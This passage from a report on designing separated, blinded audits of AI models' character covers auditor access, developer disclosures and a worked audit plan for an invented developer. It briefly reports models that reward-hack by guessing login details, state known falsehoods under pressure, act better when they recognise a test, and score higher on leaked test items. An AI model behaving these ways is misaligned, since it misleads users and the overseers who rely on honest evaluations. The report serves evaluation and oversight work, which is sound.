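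Charnock and colleagues note that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without defining what that means in practice. The Code does treat at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. In a week, a team can run scenarios it has already written, but it can rarely design new ones or repeat a test that failed. During a longer access period, however, the developer may change the model, so the auditors should record which version they tested and rerun a sample of scenarios on the released version.

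### Opening the material in stages

Access conflicts with blinding because auditors who read the training data to check for leakage also learn what the developer was trying to fix. They can avoid most of this conflict by receiving the material in a fixed order.

1. **Conduct only.** The auditors write their scenarios and test the model under a code name. They then file sealed predictions. For each trait on an agreed list, they state how likely they think it is that the violation rate exceeds a set limit, and they describe the model's character in their own words.
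2. **The specification.** The developer hands over the version it used in training and the earlier drafts. The graders score the transcripts against its criteria, the auditors file a second set of predictions, and the scores are final.
3. **The training data.** The auditors search for leaked scenarios and report the scores with and without them.
4. **Everything else.** The auditors read internal test results and deployment records, interview staff, and learn which model was which.

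Anthropic and OpenAI both publish their specifications, and auditors who have already read them can't be blinded to their contents. But they can still start an audit without knowing which passages the latest training emphasised or what the unpublished drafts contained.

The sealed predictions guard against hindsight. Someone who finds 300 dialogues about doctored accounts in the training data will easily believe they had suspected it from the start. The predictions also show what each kind of access contributed. If the auditors put the chance of a serious honesty problem at 20% after the first stage, 25% after the second and 80% once they have seen everything, most of the value came from the later material. In a similar design, Taylor and colleagues had investigators submit their verdicts before they got permission to train the models, and gave them no feedback before the second phase. But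 the second phase added both time and access, so the small improvement could have come from either.

The third stage might change a result. Suppose the model violates its specification in 16 of 400 scenarios, or 4.0%. The search finds close matches in the training data for 60 of the 400, all of which the model passed. Its violation rate on the remaining 340 is 16/340, or 4.7%. If its true rate were 4.7% on all the scenarios, it would have only about a 6% chance of passing all 60, which suggests leakage but doesn't prove it. The person who decides what counts as a match shouldn't know the scores, because they could then move the result in either direction by being strict about some scenarios and generous about others.

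Auditors who read the training data early can write scenarios that target its gaps. Auditors who wait can still do this by writing a second set of scenarios after the third stage. For example, if the data includes many dishonest businesses but no dishonest landlords, they can write about dishonest landlords. They should report the two sets separately, because scenarios aimed at a weakness will produce more violations than scenarios written blind.

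A larger team can save time by splitting into two groups instead of working in stages. One group searches the training data while the other grades, and they don't talk until both have filed their results. With either method, auditors who have read the data can't be fully blind when they audit the same developer's next model. They can run the leakage search again for that model while someone else writes the first set of scenarios.

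### Secrets and security

Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving auditors access. Training data and the methods for producing it are among their most valuable secrets, and a stolen copy of the weights would let someone else run the model. Charnock and colleagues point out that even the probabilities a model assigns to its next word can help an outsider work out its size and design. Evaluators who work for several companies might also unintentionally pass know-how between them.

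Most of these risks depend on material leaving the developer's premises, and auditors rarely need to remove any. They can study a model's internal activity through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. They can read training data in a supervised room, on accounts that expire, with a record of every file they open. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive documents to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Charnock and colleagues think safeguards like these can probably contain the risks. Their argument relies mainly on what other industries do, so a cautious developer could reasonably begin with a small trial.

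Technical methods may eventually reduce the need for trust. For example, a secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that can run an auditor's search on a developer's data without showing either side the other's material. Charnock and colleagues say that such tools must become more efficient and less burdensome before companies can rely on them at scale. Brundage and colleagues suggest having an AI model summarise material that is too sensitive to share. In a character audit, using the developer's own model for this is risky because it may share the audited model's flaw of classifying evasive answers as honest. A model from another company, running on the developer's premises, would be better.

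Overly broad confidentiality agreements can do as much harm as refusing access. METR's reviewers saw evidence about Anthropic that the public never did, and the results of a leakage search could also stay private. The contract should therefore distinguish the developer's material from the auditors' findings. The developer can forbid the auditors to quote its training data, but they should be free to publish how many scenarios matched, how the score changed when those scenarios were removed, and what they asked to see and didn't get.

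The remaining objection is that giving access takes staff time. Staff have to build the search index, supervise the reading room and answer questions, often in the busiest weeks before a launch. Charnock and colleagues recommend appointing one person to deal with the auditors and using standard terms, so that the two sides don't have to negotiate everything from scratch. Building the index is the largest job, but the developer's own staff need one anyway to check new training data for leaked scenarios.

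## Checking what AI developers have disclosed about separation

Most people who read a character audit will never see the developer's training data or talk to its staff, so they have to judge the audit from what the company publishes, mainly the system card. Six questions are enough to check whether the company has described a real separation of jobs. The table gives invented examples of a full and a partial answer to each.

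| Question | Full answer | Partial answer |
|---|---|---|
| Separate authors | Nobody who wrote audit scenarios worked on character training in the past year. | The developer names the specification's authors but not the scenario writers. |
| Separate managers | The audit lead reports to a board committee. | The developer mentions a separate evaluation team but not whom it answers to. |
| Held-out scenarios | Trainers could not open the 800 sealed scenarios, and the auditors ran them on two candidates. | Tests and training use different material. |
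| Blinded graders | Graders scored coded transcripts from four models. | The developer removed the model's name but graded only one model. |
| Outside testers of character | A named outside group chose its own scenarios and published the results. | Outsiders tested related conduct, such as sabotage. |
| Outside access to training data | Outsiders searched all the data for audit scenarios and reported the matches. | Outsiders can watch training, but the developer doesn't specify what they can search. |

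A developer that publishes nothing on one of these questions may still have good arrangements. System cards describe models rather than how staff are organized, so a company could keep its trainers and auditors apart without reporting it. If a document doesn't mention separation, readers can't conclude either that the teams were separate or that the same people did both jobs.

Anthropic is a good company to start with because it publishes a lot. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* judged that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about contamination, which is test material that ends up in training data. But it also found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contaminated data. An older card may therefore answer a question that a newer one doesn't, so readers should note the date of every answer.

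### What Anthropic keeps out of training

The newest card accompanies Anthropic's November 9 announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences between the card's opening section and those of earlier cards. Anthropic reported running most of its evaluations in-house in the opening section of the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, so it probably still does.

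In the September card, Anthropic also states that none of the evaluations in its alignment assessment share tooling, prompts or "fine-grained scenario designs" with training, except where the card clearly marks them. Many of the evaluations also cover behaviour that the company doesn't directly target in training.

This commitment is useful because it rules out copying audit scenarios directly into the training data, and because an outsider with access to that data could show that the developer had broken it by finding a single unmarked match.

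However, the word "fine-grained" is vague enough that a developer could train on the fishing-boat scenario from Anthropic's blackmail experiments, test on the one about the engineer's affair, and still truthfully say that the two scenarios had different fine-grained designs.

If many evaluations cover behaviour that Anthropic didn't target, the others presumably cover behaviour that it did. A good score is more convincing for a trait that nobody was trying to improve, so it would help to know which scores belong in which group.

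The statement also covers only material. It would still be true if the same employee wrote both training dialogues and audit scenarios, using different prompts and tools for each.

Anthropic also tested Mythos 5.1 throughout post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's conduct. This catches problems early, but repeated use of the tests can inflate the scores. To rule that out, the company would have to disclose who saw the scores and what they used them for.

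The same card is more specific about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads. Anthropic tested the model's browser use in 110 environments that it had kept out of training. For the coding tests, the card names the outside firm Gray Swan and discloses that the firm trained its attacking program on the same 40 scenarios used in the test. The card also reports an error that Gray Swan found in its results for earlier cards, where some runs labelled "without thinking" had let the model think. These details let readers decide how much to trust each figure. A developer could describe a character audit in the same way without revealing its scenarios.

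### How the constitution test does on the checklist

The results of the constitution test described earlier, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, are mixed. According to a summary of Anthropic's findings, Claude Mythos Preview scored lower on the constitution's hard constraints, its few absolute rules, than on the test's other dimensions.

Anthropic has continued to report on adherence in later cards. It reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 had improved on Sonnet 4.6, and in July it described Claude Opus 5's adherence as "particularly high".

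Successful training would produce this pattern, but so would training on the test's own criteria, which Anthropic considers concrete enough to use as a training signal. The outside audit that split the constitution into 205 tenets is some evidence of real improvement up to Sonnet 4.6. It didn't cover Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or any later model, so it can't confirm the most recent gains.

The test also leaves most of the checklist unanswered. It isn't clear who chose the 40 areas it covers, whether those people had worked on the training, or whether the judge was blinded to which model it was scoring.

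Anthropic also asks its models for their opinion of the constitution. Mythos 5.1 endorsed it slightly more than Mythos 5 did. This isn't evidence that the models follow it, because a model can approve of honesty in an interview and still be dishonest with a customer. The company trains its models on the constitution, which partly explains their approval.

### Who writes, trains and tests

Anthropic discloses more about who wrote its constitution than about who tests the model trained on it. In the acknowledgements, Anthropic identifies the lead authors, thanks the colleagues and external reviewers who contributed, and separately thanks the people who train Claude to understand and reflect the document. Anthropic therefore treats writing and training as different jobs, but the same person could do both, and the acknowledgements don't identify who tests the model.

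The September card reports that Anthropic generated tens of thousands of transcripts for targeted evaluations, and that experts spent many person-days reading hundreds of transcripts themselves. Readers would also need to know whether those experts had helped to train the model and whether they knew which model's transcripts they were reading.

In its constitution, Anthropic promises to be open about how Claude's behaviour departs from what the company intended, and gives system cards as an example of where it will do so. The September card reports such failures, including a serious one in honesty, which Anthropic puts so much weight on. Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models because it more often followed system prompts that asked it to assert things it knew were false, when it judged that the falsehoods would do little harm.

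But a company can report only the failures it finds. In the same card, Anthropic acknowledges that its automated behavioral audit has relatively thin coverage of very long tasks and of situations with several AI agents. If Claude became more condescending over a three-day project, the audit could easily miss it.

### How much Claude's review of the draft adds

The most unusual check Anthropic has disclosed is Claude Mythos 5's review of the September card's alignment section. The review described the draft as accurate but included reservations about what the draft left out. How much weight the review deserves depends on how Anthropic set it up.

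The model could read internal Slack channels that included the vast majority of the discussion about the assessment, and it could send other AI agents to look into particular points. The prompt listed what Anthropic didn't want to publish, including competitive secrets, information that could help people misuse the model, and claims that staff couldn't yet support.

In a further note, the model was asked not to read or anchor on discussions of earlier reviews of this kind, and was told where it might come across them. This is a sensible form of blinding, since a reviewer who knows that the last card was judged candid may be inclined to repeat the verdict. But it depended on the model's compliance, and removing those discussions from the channels the model could read would have been safer.

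One strength of the review is that the model could compare the published claims with internal records, which readers of a system card can't do. It spot-checked figures against the underlying data and had information that staff had corrected one comparison after finding a bug. Besides calling the account accurate, it named specific omissions, which is some evidence that the review wasn't sycophantic. Anthropic published these criticisms with its replies.

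The prompt's wording is a weakness because it revealed to the model reviewing the draft which answer its developer hoped for. It began by stating that staff would like the draft to be a broadly accurate summary, and it asked for a short opinion suitable for publication. Forensic experts shifted their scores after learning much less than that about who had hired them, although nobody knows whether a model would react the same way.

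A model that reviews a draft by comparing it with internal discussions can find concerns that staff raised and then left out, but it will probably miss a problem that nobody noticed. If every scenario writer had forgotten to test for flattery, the Slack channels would contain no discussion of it and the draft would look complete.

Nobody outside the company can tell how many omissions the model would normally catch. Anthropic could measure this by deleting ten known findings from a copy of the draft and asking a fresh instance of the model to review it. A favourable verdict on the real draft would be strong evidence that little was left out if the model noticed nine of the ten deletions, but very weak evidence if it noticed only three. Repeating the review would also show whether the model's answers are consistent.

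Anthropic calls Claude's review an experimental source of additional assurance, which seems about right. The review is similar to a well-informed internal proofread, and it shouldn't count as outside testing or blinded grading. Anthropic appears to be making it a regular practice, since its August 2026 risk report also has a section for Claude's review.

A model with this access could also help with the checklist. Internal messages may show who wrote the audit scenarios, whether those people also worked on training, and whether anyone described a scenario to the trainers. Anthropic asked the model only about the draft, but next time it could also ask these questions and publish the answers, preferably after an outside evaluator has checked them.

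### Outsiders working inside Anthropic

Anthropic has recently started to bring evaluators into the company. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 18, 2026), it announced that Accenture, a consulting firm, would conduct alignment assessments, attack models to find their weaknesses, and test safeguards. Embedded evaluators are supposed to have access comparable to an employee's, so that they can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about how to build and release it, and talk to staff.

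People with that much access could probably answer all six questions on the checklist. But Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. There is also no settled way to pay for the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) sets out what the company wants from evaluators. Among other things, they need expertise in how evaluations go wrong, and they should not own shares in Anthropic or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture deserves a closer look by that standard because it helps businesses and governments deploy AI, which gives it a commercial interest in whether customers trust the models it evaluates.

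The October announcement also gave employee-like access to a team from METR, the nonprofit that had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. The team therefore depends on Anthropic for workspace, accounts and continued access, even if it doesn't depend on the company for money.

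Anthropic can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings, but the terms have improved, as Jurkovic and colleagues expected, since the October review, which Anthropic could have vetoed. For its November assessment, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

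So far, little of this outside work is about character. METR has mostly examined catastrophic risk and how much AI speeds up research. The Fable 5.2 card's alignment section has a part about testing by the UK AI Security Institute, according to Mowshowitz's list of its contents. Accenture's alignment assessments could cover traits such as honesty and flattery, but Anthropic hasn't promised that they will.

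Anthropic now requires external evaluations to run with its blocking safeguards on, which could affect a character audit because the safeguards can pass a request to an older model. This happened in 23% of Fable 5.1's runs in one of Gray Swan's tests. The safeguards would interfere much less with a test of warmth than with a test of hacking, but outside auditors should still ask which model wrote each reply. Anthropic also has some external evaluators test versions without harmlessness training, so the restriction doesn't apply to everyone in the same way.

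Access to training data is the hardest item to judge. Anthropic hasn't specified whether embedded evaluators can search that data for audit scenarios or can only watch the model in training.

The company's own staff have shown how useful such access can be. While reviewing the training of Mythos 5.1, they found that some computer-use exercises had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login details. Related cheating then appeared in exercises held out of training. Staff checked every exercise of that type and removed the faulty ones from future runs. An outsider with only chat access might have seen the model guess a password, but couldn't have traced the behavior to the training exercises.

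### Google, OpenAI and Meta

Google has described separating staff as well as material. Its 2024 technical report on the Gemini 1.5 models describes "assurance evaluations", which a group outside the model development team runs at important points in training. The group keeps its test data strictly held out and gives only general findings to the people who train the model. This answers two of the six questions better than Anthropic's statement about overlap does.

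However, those evaluations mainly covered safety, such as whether a model produced content that broke Google's policies, so a model could pass them all and still flatter its users. The wording is also from 2024, and Google may have changed its process since.

OpenAI wrote in February 2025 that it had begun collecting difficult prompts to test how well its models followed each principle in the Model Spec. Models helped generate the prompts, and human experts reviewed them. This shows that OpenAI tests compliance, but not whether the experts reviewed the prompts for an independent audit team or for the team that trains the model.

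Later in 2025, the news site TechCrunch reported that OpenAI was moving its Model Behavior team into the larger group responsible for post-training. The team of about 14 researchers worked on how ChatGPT interacts with people, including its personality. The move may well help OpenAI build better models, since the people with ideas about character now work more closely with the people who can train it. It would be a problem for an audit if the merged group also had the final say on whether the training had worked, but the reorganisation alone doesn't show whether it does.

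OpenAI and Anthropic are both expanding their work with outside evaluators. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that many questions remain about the field's independence and the state of its science.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the best evidence on outside access at several companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR was assessing the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside these companies, so its report can't replace a character audit. But it shows that four competitors were willing to let the same outside group examine unreleased models.

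METR also said that, except where noted in its report, no other redacted information from any of the companies was important to its conclusions. Its heavily redacted November assessment of Anthropic addressed a different question, but the contrast suggests that as outsiders see more, a larger share of what they learn may have to stay private.

The table below applies the checklist. "Not found" means that no statement turned up, though one may exist. "Not checked" means that the comparison didn't cover the company's current documents on that question. The table omits xAI and all Chinese developers because the comparison didn't cover them.

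| Question | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate authors | Partly disclosed: constitution names its lead authors (January 2026) | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Separate managers | Not found (system card, September 1, 2026) | Partly disclosed, for safety tests (technical report, 2024); current wording not checked | Not checked; press report of a merged team (2025) | Not checked |
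| Held-out scenarios | Partly disclosed: different tooling, prompts and detailed designs (system card, September 1, 2026) | Partly disclosed, for safety tests (technical report, 2024); current wording not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Blinded graders | Not found (system card, September 1, 2026) | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Outside testers of character | Partly disclosed: outside alignment testing (system card, November 2026) | Partly disclosed: misalignment risk only (METR, February to March 2026) | Partly disclosed: misalignment risk only (METR, February to March 2026) | Partly disclosed: misalignment risk only (METR, February to March 2026) |
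| Outside access to training data | Partly disclosed: embedded evaluators can watch training (announcement, September 18, 2026) | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

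## A worked plan for a separated and blinded character audit

None of the disclosures described above covers a separated and blinded audit from start to finish, so this section uses an invented developer, Bramling, with an invented model and results. The formulas and cited studies are real.

Bramling is about to give a model its character training. It has saved a checkpoint from just before that training and will save another just after. It wants to know how often the finished model breaks its specification, and how much better the model looks on scenarios the training team already knows.

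### The timeline

| Week | Step | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Freeze the specification and write the analysis plan | Specification author and audit lead |
| 1 to 5 | Write 870 scenarios without seeing any training data | Scenario team |
| 5 | Seal the scenarios | Audit lead |
| 6 | Run both checkpoints | Audit lead's engineers |
| 7 | Grade coded transcripts | Judge model and human graders |
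| 8 | Lock the grades, reveal the labels, search the training data for the scenarios | Coordinator and an outside auditor |
| 8 to 10 | Check facts, then publish | Bramling, then the auditors |

A board committee appoints the audit lead, who doesn't report to anyone on the training or launch teams. The scenario team has four writers, none of whom has worked on character training in the past year. At 40 minutes a scenario, each writer needs about four weeks. They can work while the model is still training, so only the last five weeks of the audit have to happen after training ends.

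The training team hands over 870 scenarios that it used freely during training. Its set and the audit team's set cover the same 29 parts of the specification, with 30 scenarios per part in each set, but neither team sees the other's work before the audit ends.

The analysis plan makes the violation rate on the independent set the main measure. It allows only one finished model to be tested on the sealed scenarios, and it fixes the model's settings, which can change the result a great deal. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small reasoning model on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful. With reasoning on, the model gave acceptable answers to questions about its own self-interest almost as often as a version trained only on good advice. With reasoning off, it did so 30 percentage points less often. Bramling uses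 its default setting for the main result and adds a smaller run with reasoning off.

The audit lead seals the scenarios under the rules described earlier. An outside body could also hold them. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a similar arrangement, announced in July 2026, in which the US standards agency tests models on data that their developers can't access.

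Each checkpoint then goes through all 1,740 scenarios three times, which produces 10,440 transcripts in total. Both checkpoints should run on the same servers, because Kaplan's readings of one unchanged model varied by up to about three points between servers, almost as much as the effect Bramling is looking for.

The coordinator blinds the transcripts and adds planted ones, as described earlier. A judge model from another company grades all of them, and people read a sample.

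### Measuring inflation

When the coordinator reveals the labels, the violation rates are as follows:

| Scenario set | Before character training | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training team's | 14% | 2% | 12 points |
| Independent | 15% | 7% | 8 points |

The excess improvement is 12 − 8, or 4 points, so a third of the progress on the training team's own scenarios did not carry over to scenarios the team had never seen. If Bramling had tested only its own set, it would have reported a violation rate of 2%.

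The two final rates differ by 5 points, but 1 of those points comes from the independent set being slightly harder for the model. That 1-point gap already existed at the earlier checkpoint, before character training, when neither set could have influenced that training.

Economists call this method difference-in-differences and often use it to study new laws. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of US states that expanded public health insurance. Researchers compare how much coverage changed in those states with how much it changed in states without the expansion. In Bramling's audit, the training team's scenarios correspond to the states that expanded insurance.

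The method suits developers because they keep their own earlier checkpoints, while outsiders usually have nothing comparable. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) examined 12 models and 11 public tests, and for nine of the tests it found no model that had definitely not seen the questions. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?*, an outside audit of Claude's constitution, had a related problem. It acknowledges that it couldn't separate the effect of training on the specification from that of other training or of models recognising the test. Comparing checkpoints from just before and just after character training would largely separate the effect of that training from the effect of other training.

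Some evidence from tests of ability suggests that comparing two sets can detect leakage. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) compared models that had seen test questions with models that hadn't. Fine-tuning on example answers widened the gap between them on the leaked test but not on an unleaked test of the same skill. Reinforcement learning, however, seemed to turn some of the leaked material into real improvement. Likewise, some of Bramling's 8-point fall could come from practice on the training team's scenarios and still be a real gain.

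### What the earlier checkpoint cannot correct

The calculation assumes that, without leakage or overfitting, both sets would have improved by the same amount. Nobody can test this directly. *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies* (Zeldow and Hatfield, 2021) explains that a baseline removes a constant difference between two groups but not a difference in how they change over time. Suppose the training team's scenarios are mostly short chats and the independent ones are mostly long tasks with tools. If character training works better on chats, the excess will include that difference even if nothing leaked. Giving both teams the same 29 topics helps, and they should agree on the mix of formats too.

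Renson and Westreich (2025) point out in *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* that the answer can also depend on whether the analyst subtracts rates or compares ratios. The choice makes little difference for Bramling. The independent rate fell to 7/15 of its starting level, and the same proportional fall would have taken the training team's set from 14% to 6.5%. It reached 2%, so the excess fall is 4.5 points instead of 4.

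But suppose the training team's set had started at 30% and fallen to 14%. Subtraction predicts a fall to 22%, which leaves an excess of 8 points, while the ratio predicts 14%, which leaves none. The analysis plan should therefore name the method in advance, and the sets should start at similar rates.

Discarding scenarios until the two sets have similar violation rates would be a mistake, because selecting scenarios by their results introduces its own bias. Suppose the earlier checkpoint has a 10% chance of failing each scenario on any run, and the training team runs 1,000 scenarios once and keeps the roughly 100 it fails. The violation rate on the kept scenarios is 100% in those first runs but will fall to about 10% when they are run again, even with no training in between. Bramling avoids this by fixing both sets first and then running the earlier checkpoint on them again.

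Fresh runs remove the effect of luck but not every effect of selection. Anthropic warns that scenarios found by searching for failures often contain details tailored to the models used in the search. A later model might pass because a detail no longer triggers the failure, even though a slightly different version of the scenario would.

The training team's scenarios must also be absent from the earlier checkpoint's training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that some base models, which have had only the first stage of training, could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers. If the training team's scenarios had been in Bramling's pretraining data, the earlier checkpoint might have started at 8% on them instead of 14%. The fall to 2% would then be only 6 points, less than the fall on the independent set, and comparing the two would not reveal the leakage.

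The most serious limit is that subtraction cancels any inflation that affects both sets equally. A model may learn during training to recognise tests and behave better in all of them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) followed two open models through their training. The models' internal activity already distinguished test questions from real users' requests before fine-tuning, and did so more clearly afterwards. In the smaller model, the share of answers that at least hinted at a test rose from about 0.5% to 3.7%.

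So the 4-point excess is only the inflation specific to the training team's scenarios, and the true violation rate with real users could be higher than 7%. Bramling can look for warning signs with two measures from the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). One is how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it is being tested. The other comes from asking the model afterwards whether a transcript came from a test. If both figures rise sharply between the two checkpoints, Bramling should put less trust in the 8-point improvement.

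### How many transcripts the audit needs

A small audit could easily miss a 4-point excess or find one by chance. The usual planning standard is 80% power at 5% significance, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the chosen size and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect.

For violation rates, the number of transcripts needed in each group is roughly *n* = 7.85 × *V* / *d*². Here *d* is the difference to detect, and *V* is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the groups, where *p* is each group's violation rate. The 7.85 comes from (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the chosen significance level and 0.84 to the chosen power.

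- **Telling 2% from 5%.** *V* is 0.0196 + 0.0475 = 0.0671 and *d* is 0.03, so each of the two groups needs about 585 transcripts.
- **Detecting the 4-point excess.** *V* is 0.1204 + 0.0196 + 0.1275 + 0.0651 = 0.3326 and *d* is 0.04, so each of the four groups needs about 1,630.

The second figure is much larger because the excess combines the random errors of four rates. Detecting an excess half as large would take about four times as many transcripts.

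Both figures apply only if every transcript comes from a different scenario. Bramling runs each scenario three times, and a model that fails a scenario once is more likely to fail it again. If the correlation between runs is 0.3, the required number of transcripts is multiplied by 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.3, or 1.6.

| Goal | One run per scenario | Three runs per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Tell 2% from 5% | 585 transcripts per group | 936 transcripts from 312 scenarios |
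| Detect the 4-point excess | 1,630 transcripts per group | about 2,610 transcripts from 870 scenarios |

Three runs per scenario therefore use more computing but need far fewer scenarios, which is why Bramling chose them. If running the model were the main expense, Bramling should use more scenarios with fewer runs each. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) shows that this gives a more precise average for the same total number of runs. Repeats also help identify which scenarios a model really fails. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single response to a prompt agreed with the majority of 20 responses only 92.5% of the time, and reaching 95% agreement took three responses.

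A correlation of 0.3 may be optimistic, because Mustahsan and colleagues measured 0.30 to 0.77 on one set of tasks for AI agents. At 0.7 the multiplier would be 2.4, and Bramling would need about 1,300 scenarios in each set. Bramling should measure the correlation in a pilot of perhaps 50 scenarios that it won't use again, though a pilot that small gives only a rough value.

Both checkpoints face the same scenarios, so the analyst can compare them scenario by scenario. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calls the resulting gain in precision "free" because it requires no extra runs. If the two checkpoints' chances of failing each scenario have a correlation of 0.5, about 665 scenarios per set would be enough. Bramling doesn't know that correlation in advance, so it plans for 870.

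Without the precision gained from pairing, the 95% confidence interval for the excess runs from 1.2 to 6.8 percentage points. Bramling can be fairly sure that some inflation exists but can't tell whether it is trivial or large. The 7% violation rate on the independent set is a more precise estimate, with an interval of 5.8% to 8.2%.

These intervals allow for the different scenarios that other writers would have written. NIST's *New Report* distinguishes a model's performance on a fixed set of questions from its performance across all similar questions, and Bramling wants to know its performance across all similar questions. An analyst who treats repeated runs as independent will get intervals that are too narrow. On one reading test where many questions shared a passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one.

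### Isolating grader bias

The judge graded all four groups blind, so knowledge of the labels can't explain the 4-point excess. Bramling still wants to know how much the labels would have mattered, because it has published unblinded audits in the past.

For each checkpoint, the coordinator takes one transcript from each of 800 independent scenarios. The judge scores each transcript twice, in separate sessions, first without a label and then with a label identifying it as from before or after character training.

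| Checkpoint | Violations found without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Before character training | 15.0% | 14.5% |
| After | 7.0% | 5.0% |
| Fall | 8.0 points | 9.5 points |

The improvement looked 1.5 points larger when the judge saw the labels. Suppose the two sessions disagreed on 36 of the 800 transcripts from each checkpoint. The interval for the later checkpoint's 2-point drop is then 0.5 to 3.5 points, so the judge was clearly more lenient when it knew that a transcript came from the trained model. The interval for the 1.5-point exaggeration is −0.6 to 3.6 points, so the test is too small to show that the labels distort the comparison.

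Some disagreement would occur even if both sessions were blind, so Bramling should also score a few hundred transcripts twice without labels. In Kaplan's study, the judge gave the same verdict 98.5% of the time when it rescored 600 replies.

With human graders, the coordinator can randomly assign each transcript to one person who sees the label and another who doesn't. But people can't read thousands of long transcripts, and with 200 from each checkpoint, the coordinator could reliably detect only a bias of about four points or more.

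### A cheaper version

A small team can't produce 10,440 transcripts, but it doesn't need to measure inflation if it never publishes the inflated score. It can test both checkpoints on independent scenarios alone. Detecting a fall from 15% to 7% takes about 236 transcripts per checkpoint, so running 240 scenarios once on each checkpoint would be enough. One person could write the scenarios in a little over a month. If the team tried to measure inflation with only 240 transcripts in each of four groups, it could reliably detect only an excess of about 10 points or more.

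With a limited budget, the team should add protections in this order:

1. **Scenarios from someone who has never seen the training data.** This person can be a colleague from another department or a researcher at a university. The team publishes the score on these scenarios and doesn't use them to choose between models.
2. **A dated analysis plan.** It takes an afternoon to write down the headline measure and the grounds for excluding a transcript, along with a promise to publish the result whatever it is.
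3. **Blind grading.** A short script can remove the names and shuffle the two checkpoints together, and a judge model from another company can grade them.
4. **An outsider who regrades 100 random transcripts.** This will reveal gross leniency, though not a bias of a few points.
5. **Repeated runs and the two-set comparison.** These come last because they need the most transcripts.

Independent scenarios come first because every later step can miss a fault if the scenarios leak to the trainers. Perfectly blind graders would have passed the model that Kutasov and colleagues trained on scenarios like their test, even though it misbehaved elsewhere. Blinding comes third because a team that forgets to blind its graders can have the transcripts graded again, but it can't undo a leak.

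Repeat grading by the same judge is a poor use of money. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings from one model contained about as much information as one or two independent ratings. A second judge from a different company is likely to add more.

Public scenarios can't replace the independent set, because trainers may have seen them, but they do save the work of writing new ones. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) started with the 181 that come with Petri 2.0, removed 32 that didn't suit its experiments, and drew 50 of the rest at random to save money. Random selection is a good habit for any team that has to cut its list, because it stops people from keeping their favourites.

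### Signs that the plan has failed

Some failures ruin only the grades, and others ruin the scenarios. The audit lead should agree on how to respond to each before the audit starts.

| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| The training data contains a sealed scenario | Report the score with and without it; if there are many matches, write a new set |
| The model can complete a sealed scenario from its opening lines | Treat the scenario as leaked even if the search found nothing |
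| Someone reveals the labels before the grades are final | Discard the affected grades and use new graders |
| Graders can tell which model wrote a transcript (a high Bang's index) | Remove more clues and regrade, or report the grading as unblinded |
| The judge misses most of the planted faults | Replace the judge and regrade everything |
| Two runs of the same checkpoint differ by more than chance would explain | Look for a change in settings or servers, then rerun |
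| The team tested extra candidates on the sealed set | Test the chosen model again on new scenarios |
| The specification changed after week 1 | Grade against the frozen version and publish both texts |

Deciding what counts as a leaked scenario can be hard. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) defines its loosest kind of contamination as training text drawn from roughly the same source as the test, and Bramling will certainly find some, because both teams worked from one specification. *IronLLM* (2026), a paper on small language models, offers a workable rule for fine-tuning data, which counts an example as contaminated only if it has the same meaning as a test question and tests the same thing. The rule excludes related examples that someone wrote independently.

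Under that rule, the earlier example of a florist who hides a debt from a lender would match the baker scenario if both test whether the model corrects a false financial statement. A dialogue about a florist who wants a kinder way to turn down a supplier would not match it.
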